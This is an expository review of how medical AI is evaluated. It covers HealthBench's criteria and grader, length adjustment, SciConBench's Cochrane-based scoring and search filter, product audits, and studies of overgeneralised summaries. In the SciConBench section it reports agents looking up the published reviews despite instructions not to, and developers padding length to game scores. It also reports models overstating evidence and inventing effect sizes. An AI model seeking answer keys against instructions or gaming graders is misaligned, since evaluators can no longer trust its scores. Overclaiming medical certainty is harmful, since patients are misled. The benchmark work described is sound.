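HealthBench also sorts its conversations into seven themes: emergency referrals, seeking context, global health, health data tasks, communication suited to the user's expertise, depth of response, and responding under uncertainty. The last theme makes a distinction the climate framework doesn't, between uncertainty the model can reduce by asking the user for missing information and uncertainty that exists because medicine has no firm answer.

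Physicians tagged the conversations accordingly. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) uses these tags to compare how often physicians disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion. The middle column shows the behaviour that the theme and axes are meant to reward in each case.

| Physicians' tag | Suitable behaviour | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
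| No uncertainty | Answer plainly, without needless hedges or questions | 13.2% |
| Only irreducible uncertainty (the medicine itself is ambiguous) | Hedge to suit the evidence | 13.4% |
| Some reducible uncertainty (missing context or ambiguous phrasing) | Ask for the missing details, or give advice that depends on them | 28.0% |

One user demands a definitive cause for a headache and refuses to give any more information. Follow-up questions would be pointless, so the criteria give 5 points for suitable hedging or conditional advice and 5 for answering the query and recommending professional advice. Dr. Info responded that it couldn't diagnose the headache, listed possible causes, and earned all 10 points.

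*ClinAlign* (2026), which uses a similar scheme to train models, defines irreducible uncertainty as anything that can't be resolved remotely. That would include uncertainty about a lump that a biopsy could easily identify. A criterion that only checks for a hedge would treat this the same as uncertainty about a treatment whose effects nobody knows, but the difference matters to a patient, who can get an answer about the lump by having a test.

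The disagreement rates suggest that physicians largely agree on how to handle unsettled medical questions but often disagree on what to do about missing information. Borgohain and Mariathas propose adding the missing information to the test conversations. This would make grading more consistent, but it would remove the cases that test whether a model detects missing information. Clearer criteria for when a model should ask for more information and when it should answer would preserve those cases. Either change would have a limited effect, because the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

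### Checking the grader against physicians

To check GPT-4.1's grading, OpenAI collected 60,896 judgements from 186 physicians on whether an answer met a given "consensus" criterion. Several physicians had agreed beforehand on each of the 34 criteria, which apply to many conversations. Most cases were judged by two physicians, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They chose "met" 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Cohen's kappa is therefore roughly 0.36, so agreement was well above chance but far from strong.

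The check uses macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, "met" and "not met". The F1 score for a label combines how often the physicians agree when the grader uses that label with how often the grader agrees when the physicians use it. A grader that labelled every criterion "met" would match 77% of the physicians' judgements but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44, because its F1 score for "not met" would be zero.

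GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians. On the same measure, *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.672 for physicians' agreement with one another and 0.698 for agreement between physicians and another AI grader, Gemma-4-31B. GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with physicians about as much as they agree with each other. This makes it a reasonable substitute for one physician, but it doesn't show that either is right when they disagree.

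OpenAI's physicians also validated the grader only on the consensus criteria, which are shared across conversations, and this leaves out most of the benchmark. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's criteria to 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries, and 85% of the criteria it used were specific to one conversation. Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on these specific criteria, and on the consensus criteria it scored one OpenAI model 6.4 points lower than OpenAI had. Two graders can evidently match physicians about equally well and still give noticeably different scores.

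### Results from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI reported these percentage scores in 2025. The first three models came out before or around the same time as HealthBench, and GPT-5 came out later that year.

| Model | All conversations | Hard subset | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 91.5 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |

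GPT-4o did well on the general behaviours that physicians had agreed on, so it must have lost most of its points on details specific to each conversation. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that worst-case performance at release was a third lower and that models were still unreliable in emergencies and at seeking context.

Completeness appears to be the weakest axis. On the hard subset, Dr. Info scored 0.75 for communication and 0.73 for accuracy but 0.58 for completeness. The absolute scores call for caution because Dr. Info's makers ran the test. But *Cura 1T* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different model, which lost far more points through omissions than through penalties. Completeness was also among the lowest scores in the climate study.

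In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, with 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries. About a third come from physicians looking for weaknesses in models. Becker's reported in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* that a version of GPT-5.4 set up for clinicians scored 59.0, compared with 48.1 for the ordinary GPT-5.4, 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 43.7 for physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access. The physicians' score is a poor measure of how well they treat patients, because a specialist's short reply to a colleague can be sound and still miss many of the grading criteria.

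By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed a score of 63.4 for that model, 60.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In November, the InclusionMed team dropped the original HealthBench from its comparison because current models scored nearly the same on it, but it kept HealthBench Professional and ran each case eight times. The table shows results by skill for four of the top ten models overall, and the median for all ten.

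| Skill | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Median of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 82.0 | 69.8 | 64.4 | 61.4 | 69.1 |
| Evidence-based medicine | 62.4 | 61.0 | 57.0 | 58.7 | 58.7 |
| Clinical decision-making | 63.6 | 59.5 | 52.8 | 51.2 | 55.5 |
| Safety and ethics | 62.5 | 58.9 | 51.0 | 21.0 | 48.8 |
| Medical calculation | 56.3 | 48.4 | 54.0 | 42.6 | 47.0 |

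All ten models did best on patient communication. They differed most on safety and ethics, where DeepSeek scored 21.0 despite nearly matching Gemini on clinical decision-making. A hospital that chose a model by its total score would miss the differences in safety and ethics.

### Longer answers and the length adjustment

A longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) acknowledges that developers could use length to raise scores without making answers more useful, and it introduces adjusted scores for the whole HealthBench family. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula:

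$$s_{\text{len}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of the answer in characters and $c$ sets the size of the penalty. The score of a 2,000-character answer is unchanged, and each further 500 characters lowers the score by 1.47 points out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, 2.99 on HealthBench and 3.92 on the hard subset. Shorter answers gain points at the same rate.

Adjusting for answer length can remove an apparent difference between models. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 50.8 on HealthBench and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 47.9, but GPT-5.3 Instant's answers were about 500 characters shorter. After the adjustment, both models scored 49.6.

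The length adjustment can also reverse a ranking. On the hard subset, KMed-31B, a medical model, has an adjusted score of 25.3, compared with 41.2 for the larger GPT-5.6 Sol. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700. Without the adjustment, KMed-31B would have led by roughly 41.7 to 38.9.

This makes the adjusted score much better for comparisons, but the size of the penalty is open to question. OpenAI estimated it by running its own models at different levels of verbosity, and an extra paragraph from another company's model may add more or less value than one from OpenAI's. The straight-line rule also gives odd results for very short answers. On the hard subset, an empty answer would gain 15.7 points before any penalties, while GPT-5.5 Instant's full answers score 22.9.

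The adjustment also doesn't stop developers from training for the criteria. The Cura 1T team trained a model on examples that resemble HealthBench's criteria and raised its score on HealthBench Professional from 50.3 to 66.2. An earlier version's average score of 60.1 looked like a clear improvement, but the team rejected that version because the answers that got worse had lost about 25 points.

### Physicians' opinions and graded evidence

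*GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival benchmark, argues that HealthBench's criteria have no formal link to the medical evidence hierarchy and that HealthBench gives no clear reason for weighting some more heavily than others. In the haemophilia example, HealthBench doesn't explain why mentioning fluids is worth 7 points and mentioning a specific dose is worth 8.

Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, think medical AI is repeating doctors' mistake of relying too heavily on individual experts' opinions. Evidence-based medicine arose in the 1990s because of that mistake. If opinion is the standard, a model will lose marks for answers that are better than the experts'. Kaul and Khurshid want evaluations to use data on what happened to real patients after treatment.

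Basing the criteria on clinical guidelines wouldn't satisfy Kaul and Khurshid, who consider guidelines fairly coarse and say they often hide uncertainty and differences between patients. Treatment data couldn't replace physicians on every axis, because it doesn't show whether a model should have asked another question or whether a patient would understand the answer.

The stronger objection is that a criterion can be worth the same number of points whether the guideline behind it rests on large trials or on weak studies. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) shows how a benchmark could fix this while keeping HealthBench's formula. Each of its questions has a recorded certainty rating, some criteria give points for conveying that rating, and others deduct points for overclaiming. An answer loses 6 points for a fabricated citation, more than the 5 it can gain for getting both the direction and the size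 of an effect right. The criteria are still drafts, and a script generated most of them. SciConBench uses the conclusions of systematic reviews instead of physician-written criteria.

### OpenAI as examiner and candidate

OpenAI designed HealthBench, grades answers with its own models and publishes comparisons with competitors' models. For the September 2026 results, it ran the Claude models itself and used GPT-5.4 as the grader. AI judges can favour their own company's models, as the climate study and K-Bench suggest.

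OpenAI released HealthBench openly, so others can run it. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol led Claude Opus 5 by 4.1 points (60.5 to 56.4), while the KMed-31B team found a lead of only 1.3 points (59.1 to 57.8). That team turned off the models' extended reasoning, which may explain the difference, but a lead that shrinks this much with the settings is weak evidence that one model is better. In InclusionMed's runs, GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the top ten models in all six named specialties, which supports OpenAI's claim that it leads on this test. However, InclusionMed followed the benchmark's original scoring procedure, so its runs don't rule out bias in the criteria or the grader.

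A better test would have graders from several companies, and some physicians, score the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. OpenAI has done part of this, though it ran the comparison itself. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes a separate panel of physicians who compared models' answers with answers written by other physicians, across 3,500 reviewed responses.

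## SciConBench and the conclusions of systematic reviews

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciConBench, a benchmark for AI agents, here meaning language models that can search the web and read pages before they answer. The benchmark takes its reference answers from systematic reviews, which pool the published studies on a question and grade how certain the evidence is.

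### What Cochrane reviewers conclude

All the reviews come from Cochrane, where a review can take more than two years to produce. One of them, published in October 2025, examined cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia in people with cancer. The reviewers searched research databases and trial registries and included 21 randomised trials with 2,431 participants. They assessed the trials' risk of bias, combined the results and graded the evidence. They concluded that the therapy may slightly improve how well people feel they sleep, and rated most of the evidence as low or very low certainty.

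GRADE ratings can differ within a review. In Schünemann and colleagues' example of giving children probiotics with antibiotics, the evidence that probiotics prevent diarrhoea has moderate certainty for children under five and low certainty for older children. A single verdict that probiotics work would hide this difference.

Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2019), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, give reviewers standard wording that combines the size of an effect with the certainty of the evidence. This is the wording for a large effect:

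| Certainty | Wording |
|---|---|
| High | The treatment results in a large reduction |
| Moderate | The treatment likely results in a large reduction |
| Low | The treatment may result in a large reduction |
| Very low | The evidence is uncertain |

They illustrate the need for such wording with a review of free cataract surgery. The review estimated that waiving the fee nearly doubled uptake (risk ratio 1.94), but the evidence was of low certainty. If the reviewers had written that waiving fees "increases" uptake, readers could have taken an uncertain effect as established. However, some people whom Santesso and colleagues surveyed pointed out that "may" could be read as "may or may not".

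### From reviews to questions and reference answers

Each Cochrane review has separate sections for its objectives and its authors' conclusions. An OpenAI model turned the objectives into a question, for example about the benefits and risks of drug treatment before surgery for uterine fibroids, and the authors' conclusions became the reference answer. The benchmark has about 9,200 question-answer pairs, and the team adds newly published reviews every month.

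Two medical students checked 100 of the questions. They judged 92% faithful to each review's objectives and 96% clear and answerable. One of the faulty questions was about stem cell injections for arthritis of the knee. The review's objectives also included keeping it up to date, and the model turned this into a second question about how to do so.

For the main test, Jung and colleagues used 268 reviews published after January 2025, the latest training cutoff of any model tested, so none of the models could have memorised them. The agents had to write a one-paragraph conclusion, and the prompt told them to describe the strengths and limitations of the evidence and to state when it was limited, weak or inconsistent. The basic prompt in the climate study gave no such instruction, so the models there had less reason to mention uncertainty.

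### How an answer gets its score

The first stage turns the paragraph into atomic facts, in six steps:

1. A program splits the paragraph into sentences and drops any that carry no information.
2. GPT-5.1 breaks each sentence into single facts.
3. GPT-5.1 replaces vague references such as "they" with the names of the things they refer to.
4. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, restores missing comparisons and conditions.
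5. GPT-5-mini removes facts that are irrelevant to the question.
6. GPT-5-mini removes duplicates.

The reference answers go through the same steps except the fifth, because the reviewers wrote them to answer the question. They contain about 10 facts on average, while the agents' answers contain about 16 to 54, depending on the system.

An AI judge, GPT-5.4-mini, then compares each fact in the agent's answer with the review's abstract and plain-language summary. It labels the fact "supported" if the review states or directly implies it, "contradicted" if the two conflict, and "not supported" if the review doesn't settle the matter. Precision is the share of supported facts, reduced by the share of contradicted ones:

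$$P = \frac{S}{N}\left(1 - \frac{C}{N}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of facts in the answer, $S$ the number supported and $C$ the number contradicted. If an answer contains 10 facts, of which 6 are supported, 1 is contradicted and 3 are neither, its precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

Recall is the share of facts in the reference answer that the agent's answer also contains. F1 combines the two, and is high only if both are high:

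$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If the reference answer has 8 facts and the agent's answer covers 4, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.52. Jung and colleagues calculate F1 for each answer and then average the results.

A contradiction lowers precision only slightly. If the contradicted fact in the example had been unsupported instead, precision would have been 0.60 rather than 0.54. In an answer with 30 facts, 18 of them supported, one contradiction lowers precision from 0.60 to 0.58. The penalty is the same whether the agent misreports a minor side effect or reverses the main finding.

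The score doesn't measure how well an answer is presented. Rewriting the answer as separate facts also removes much of the polish that could sway an AI judge. Longer answers tend to have higher recall but lower precision, so adding length doesn't raise the score as easily as it does on HealthBench.

### How uncertainty becomes a fact to check

SciConBench treats statements about the strength of the evidence the same way as statements about treatments. In one example from the instructions to GPT-5.1, the reviewers downgraded the evidence because of imprecision, and this becomes the fact that imprecision reduced the certainty of the evidence on that topic. An agent loses recall if it leaves this fact out and loses precision if it calls the same evidence strong.

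Certainty also matters in facts about effects. Jung and colleagues instructed the doctors who tested the judge to count a fact as supported only if its certainty and scope matched the review's, and to count an overstatement as a contradiction. If an agent writes that waiving fees increases the uptake of cataract surgery, but the reviewers concluded only that it may increase uptake, the agent's statement counts as a contradiction, which lowers precision. It also fails to cover the reviewers' more cautious statement, which lowers recall.

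This is a stricter and better-grounded test of uncertainty than the climate framework's, because the judge has a record of how certain the evidence is. An agent can't do well by hedging everything, since calling high-certainty evidence weak also counts as a mismatch. But the benchmark gives no separate score for uncertainty. An F1 of 0.3 could come from an agent that gets effects wrong or from one that describes them correctly but overstates how certain the evidence is. Since every fact has its own label, the team could mark the facts that concern certainty and score them separately.

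The extraction step can introduce the kind of error that the judge is meant to detect. In one case, an agent wrote that "some studies" had noted fewer toxic effects of chemotherapy in people taking melatonin, and GPT-5.1 turned this into a broader claim of an association. Two doctors checked 469 extracted facts and found that 3.6% were unfaithful to the original sentence. Not all of these were overstatements, but the judge labelled only 3% to 8% of agents' facts as contradicted, so even a few extraction errors could noticeably inflate that figure.

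### Hiding the published answer

Cochrane publishes its conclusions online, so an agent with web access can look up the answer. ClimateX had the same problem with the IPCC's labels. To prevent this, SciConBench places a filter, called a clean room, between the agent and the web. The filter blocks the review and other pages that reveal its conclusions, and the paper search returns only papers published before the review.

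Jung, in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, writes that agents explicitly looked for the Cochrane reviews even though the prompt told them not to. For the systems that relied on Google, the filter acted on 50% to 82% of their Google searches. That figure alone doesn't show that agents were trying to cheat, because an ordinary search on the question will often bring up the review.

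In a test, the filter caught every target review and about 97% of all the material it should have blocked. About 7% of what it blocked was harmless. A news story that paraphrases a review without naming it could still get through. Agents from the company Perplexity don't accept outside search tools, so the team had to use Perplexity's own search settings and a list of at most 20 blocked addresses. This makes the filtered results for those agents less comparable.

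The unfiltered score is more relevant to questions that Cochrane has already answered, and the filtered score to those that no one has reviewed yet. But the agents were told to avoid Cochrane reviews, so the unfiltered score may understate how useful an agent would be if told to look for the best available review.

### The results

The table gives the average F1 for some of the systems. "Deep research" agents carry out many searches before writing a long answer. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are open-weight models that the team added later. Their training cut-offs aren't public, so some of the reviews may be in their training data.

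| System | No search | Open search | Filtered search |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.298 | 0.469 | 0.320 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.316 | 0.445 | 0.326 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |

OpenAI's o3-deep-research had the highest score both with and without the filter, but the filter cut its F1 by a third. With the filter, its lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro is too small to detect reliably with a sample of this size.

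With the review filtered out, web search barely helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.297 with filtered search and 0.291 from memory alone, while GPT-5.1 scored slightly worse with filtered search than without search. Filtered search raised GPT-5.1's recall from 0.382 to 0.408 but lowered its precision from 0.366 to 0.294. Its answers included more of the reviewers' conclusions, along with even more added claims that the reviewers hadn't made. Jung and colleagues infer that much of the benefit of open search comes from finding the published answer. The pattern supports this, although the filter also removed some harmless pages, which could account for a little of the drop.

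Newer models have done better. In a September 2026 round of seven models, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol had the highest F1 with the filter (0.411), followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (0.324). Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest recall (0.481) but the lowest precision (0.264), for an F1 of 0.312.

That round used 185 reviews published between July 2025 and September 2026, a different set from the one behind the 0.337, so some of the gain could come from the choice of reviews. According to the project's website, Princeton's *SciConBench*, the team now tests new models on a fixed core set as well as on the latest reviews, which should make comparisons over time more reliable.

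To find out how high a score could go, Jung and colleagues submitted the reviews' own conclusions from 100 reviews as if an agent had written them. These scored 0.95, so the pipeline loses little when an answer matches the reviewers' conclusions. A second team of expert reviewers might score lower, because they might emphasise other outcomes or grade the evidence differently, and nobody has tested how far they would agree with the first team. The gap between 0.411 and 0.95 is therefore the distance from a perfect match, and an independent human expert's score could be much closer to 0.411.

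### The audit of Google's AI answers and OpenEvidence

Jung and colleagues also put the 268 questions, without a filter, to three products that people already use. Google AI Overview is the summary that appears with search results, Google AI Mode is a more conversational form of search, and OpenEvidence is a tool for clinicians.

| Product | Precision | Recall | F1 | Facts contradicted | Answers with at least one contradiction |
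|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 0.580 | 0.541 | 0.522 | 3.0% | 50.8% |
| Google AI Overview | 0.508 | 0.367 | 0.384 | 5.5% | 56.3% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.443 | 0.380 | 0.361 | 6.2% | 59.0% |

OpenEvidence did clearly better than Google's products and about as well as o3-deep-research with open search. Half of OpenEvidence's answers still contained at least one fact that the judge labelled as contradicting the review.

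The last column is a poor basis for comparing systems, because a longer answer has more chances to contain a contradiction. OpenEvidence contradicted the reviews about half as often per fact as Google AI Mode, but its answers were longer, so the two have similar figures in the last column. The problem is worse in the main test. With the filter on, DR Tulu, a small open research agent, had the lowest share of answers with a contradiction, at 44.8%, compared with 80.6% for GPT-5.1. But DR Tulu contradicted the reviews more often per fact, at 5.3% compared with 4.5% for GPT-5.1. Its answers contained about 16 facts each, while GPT-5.1's contained about 53.

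The column is also sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly marked 2% of facts as contradicted, about 45% of answers with 30 facts would appear to contain a contradiction even if every fact agreed with the review.

The team concludes that the products failed at combining the evidence, since the Cochrane reviews were available to them. However, a review being online doesn't mean that the product found and read it. Unlike ordinary searches, the questions also followed the reviewers' precise objectives and came with a request for a paragraph on the strengths, limitations and contradictions of the evidence. A typical patient asks something shorter and vaguer, and the audit doesn't show how the products would handle that.

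### What went wrong in the answers

The agents' search logs give better evidence about where the failures arise. The team read 20 randomly chosen logs and found that agents made mistakes in combining the evidence in 18 and in finding or choosing sources in 6. With so few logs, the true share with mistakes in combining the evidence could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

A common mistake was to claim that a treatment works when reviewers had called the evidence insufficient or very uncertain. Some agents did this even after retrieving the Cochrane review. Others gave precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. A reader would probably take such a figure as a sign of careful work.

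The team also examined 30 finished answers. In one, Gemini 3 Pro said that the DASH diet, designed to lower blood pressure, was a powerful way to prevent cardiovascular disease and cited "high-quality evidence". The Cochrane reviewers had found that the diet's effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths was inconclusive, based on evidence of low to very low certainty. Agents also described evidence of moderate or high certainty as weak. Other answers were too broad because they combined outcomes that the reviewers had kept separate.

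*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* gives models the same studies that the reviewers used, so they don't have to search. Most of the models were still overconfident, and unlike the human experts, they showed little scepticism towards low-quality findings. This supports the view that better search alone won't fix the problem. Jung and colleagues suggest training models to preserve the certainty language of systematic reviews.

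The paper's example of a reversed finding, about surgery for bleeding in the brain, is less convincing. According to o3-deep-research, large trials had found no statistically significant improvement in survival or recovery with early open surgery. The Cochrane reviewers concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths. These statements could both be true, because the agent's is about one type of surgery and the reviewers' is about clot removal in general. A reader of the agent's answer would still miss the reviewers' more hopeful conclusion, but this omission is closer to a slanted selection of evidence than to a false statement.

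### Unsupported facts may still be true

The most important limit on the scores is that a true fact counts against an answer if the review doesn't mention it. With the filter, 45.0% of the facts from o3-deep-research were supported, 6.3% were contradicted and 48.7% were not supported. The share of its facts that were right could therefore be anywhere from 45%, if every unsupported fact was false, to about 94%, if every one was true. An F1 of 0.337 doesn't mean that two-thirds of what the agent wrote was wrong.

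An agent can have legitimate reasons to go beyond a review. The review of the insomnia therapy was published in October but relied on a search for trials from April 2025, so an agent could find studies from the months between. Reviewers may also have excluded observational studies that reveal rare harms. Because full reviews are often behind a paywall, the judge is given only the abstract and plain-language summary, and it can mark a fact as unsupported when the evidence is in the body of the review.

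Some unsupported facts are surely false, since agents invented some effect sizes. Doctors could check a sample of unsupported facts against the wider literature to estimate how many are false. Until someone does, precision on SciConBench measures agreement with Cochrane, which is related to accuracy but not the same as it.

Recall has a similar limit. Cochrane reviewers select at most seven outcomes for their main table, and the question usually doesn't name them, so an agent has to guess. An agent that wrote about hospital stays when the reviewers had concentrated on pain would lose recall, even if a patient cared about both. Choosing which outcomes to include is a form of emphasis framing, and SciConBench adopts the reviewers' selection. This is defensible because the reviewers chose the outcomes for their importance to patients and other decision-makers, but other choices would also be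 reasonable.

### How reliable are the labels?

Two doctors labelled 129 facts for precision, using the full reviews, and 119 for recall. A third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed on 69% of the precision labels (kappa 0.519) and 83% of the recall labels (kappa 0.658). Even doctors evidently find it hard to decide whether a review supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. They took about six minutes per fact. At that rate, one person would need about 800 hours to check all the facts that o3-deep-research produced with the filter.

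Hedged wording caused some of the disagreement. For example, one fact was that extra rehabilitation after a stroke "may provide" added benefits. The agent's answer reported that higher doses of therapy generally give better results in the later phases of recovery. One doctor accepted this as support because "may" is a modest claim. The other doctor and the AI judge rejected it because the answer didn't mention therapy on top of the usual programme.

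The judge agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.512 for precision and 0.695 for recall. It matched the final precision labels 83% of the time. Some of its errors came from failing to recognise medical synonyms. Both doctors accepted a claim that antibiotics don't shorten acute rhinosinusitis in children, but the judge rejected it because the review used the terms "common cold" and "acute purulent rhinitis". Errors like this penalise agents that paraphrase more freely.

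The judge's reported scores are probably somewhat too high. Jung and colleagues tried many combinations of model, prompt and settings, then chose the best one and reported its score on the same set of facts. The chosen set-up had a macro F1 of 0.837 for precision at a temperature of 0.2 (temperature controls the randomness of a model's output). The same model and prompt scored 0.743 at a temperature of 0 and 0.728 at 1. There is no obvious reason why 0.2 should be so much better than both, and the test set contained only 19 contradicted facts, so a few lucky labels could explain much of the difference. Testing the chosen set-up on new labelled facts would give a fairer estimate.

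The judge and the agents with the highest filtered scores in both rounds all come from OpenAI. The judge is given short rewritten facts instead of the original prose, so it has less opportunity to favour a familiar style than the judges in K-Bench had. The team also tested models from Anthropic and Google as judges, but only on the facts that doctors had labelled. Rescoring the agents' answers with these models would show whether the ranking depends on the judge.

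## Overgeneralised findings in research summaries

The agents in SciConBench had to find studies and combine them, and a mistake at either step could lead to an overbroad conclusion. Summarising a single paper should be easier, because the user supplies a text that already includes the conclusion. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts to test whether the models still made conclusions broader.

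### Three ways to broaden a conclusion

The researchers coded every original and every summary as either restricted or generalised. A text is generalised if it contains at least one conclusion of any of these kinds:

- a generic, which describes a whole category without a quantifier such as "many" or "75%"
- a result in the present tense, which reaches beyond the people who took part in the study
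- a recommendation about what doctors, policymakers or others should do

One of the abstracts reported a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people with type 2 diabetes. The authors concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg was better than placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks and had no effect on body mass index. Here is how the rules would apply to four ways of rewording that conclusion:

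| Wording | Code |
|---|---|
| "Weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in the young people in the trial." | Restricted |
| "Dulaglutide improves blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes." | Generalised: a generic, and in the present tense |
| "Most young people with type 2 diabetes have better blood sugar control on dulaglutide." | Generalised: in the present tense, but "most" stops it being a generic |
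| "Doctors should consider dulaglutide for young people with type 2 diabetes." | Generalised: a recommendation |

The summary by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. It omitted the dose, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index, and it added a safety claim that wasn't in the study's conclusion.

Hedging a claim doesn't stop it from counting as generalised. For example, "Dulaglutide may improve blood sugar control" would still count, because the researchers may have avoided the broader claim for lack of evidence.

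Two people coded the texts, and a third, who didn't know where each summary came from, independently coded 100 of them. Agreement was high (kappa 0.79 to 0.95), probably because applying rules about grammar is easier than judging evidence, as SciConBench's doctors had to do.

### Results for ten models

Half of the 200 abstracts came from leading medical journals, such as *The Lancet*, and half from journals that cover many fields, such as *Nature* and *Science*. The six newer models, which Peters and Chin-Yee tested in March 2025, summarised only the medical abstracts.

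The first of the three main prompts only asked for a summary, the second told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the third told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many more of each model's 100 summaries contained one. A dash means the model didn't receive that prompt.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
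|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | −1 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +14 | +17 | +26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | +30 | +30 | +36 |
| Llama 2 70B | +31 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11 | +19 | +4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +20 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | +21 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | +26 | +48 | +67 |
| ChatGPT-4o | +45 | +55 | +60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +69 | +56 | +73 |

The study's best-known figure, 73%, is the result for Llama 3.3 70B with the accuracy prompt. It understates how often the model broadened a conclusion when it could, because only 80 of the abstracts had restricted conclusions. Llama's summaries generalised 73 of those, or 91%.

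The Utrecht University press release *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* says that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The study it describes doesn't support that wording, because the researchers checked only whether a conclusion was broader than the original, not whether it was true.

Summaries by the Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't differ significantly from the originals, although the difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to significant. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, although ChatGPT-4.5 generalised less than GPT-4 Turbo. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training on human preferences may be a cause of this trend, as it may be of models' overconfident explanations. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

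### The comparison with human-written summaries

The team also compared 100 full-length medical articles with expert summaries of them in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. The expert summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in 600 summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries.

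Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which exaggerates the difference because generalised conclusions are common. If 40% of the experts' summaries contained one, odds 4.85 times as high would put the models' share at 76%, less than twice the experts' share. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* went further by applying the comparison to Llama models and to all 4,900 summaries.

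Specialists write the digest for other specialists. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that university press offices, which have reasons to promote a finding, might generalise more often. The comparison therefore shows that careful experts can summarise a trial without broadening its conclusion, but not how models compare with most people who write about science.

### Why did asking for accuracy make summaries worse?

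Overall, the accuracy prompt nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with the simple prompt. The largest change was in DeepSeek's summaries, where the excess over the originals rose from 26 to 67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that improved.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as trying not to think of a pink elephant brings one to mind. They haven't tested this explanation, and summary length is another possibility. A summary counts as generalised if it contains even one present-tense result, so a prompt that leads a model to write more gives it more chances to include one. The statistical analysis accounted for the prompt and the temperature but not for length.

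The study tested only one wording of the accuracy prompt. A user could instead ask for something specific, such as a summary in the past tense that keeps the study population and the size of the effect. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers build in an instruction to use the past tense, but didn't test one.

### What newer models do

Nobody seems to have directly replicated Peters and Chin-Yee's study on the models of 2026. The psychologist Matt Grawitch came closest with an informal check, running the three prompts on their article with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. He reports in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that the generalisations didn't reliably appear, but one article is too few to show that the problem has gone away.

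Studies of related tasks suggest that it hasn't. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* reports that GPT-5 often overstated the strength of evidence. When asked whether an operation on the shoulder blade helps people with muscular dystrophy, it answered "yes" instead of "no evidence", even though its response noted that there were no randomised trials.

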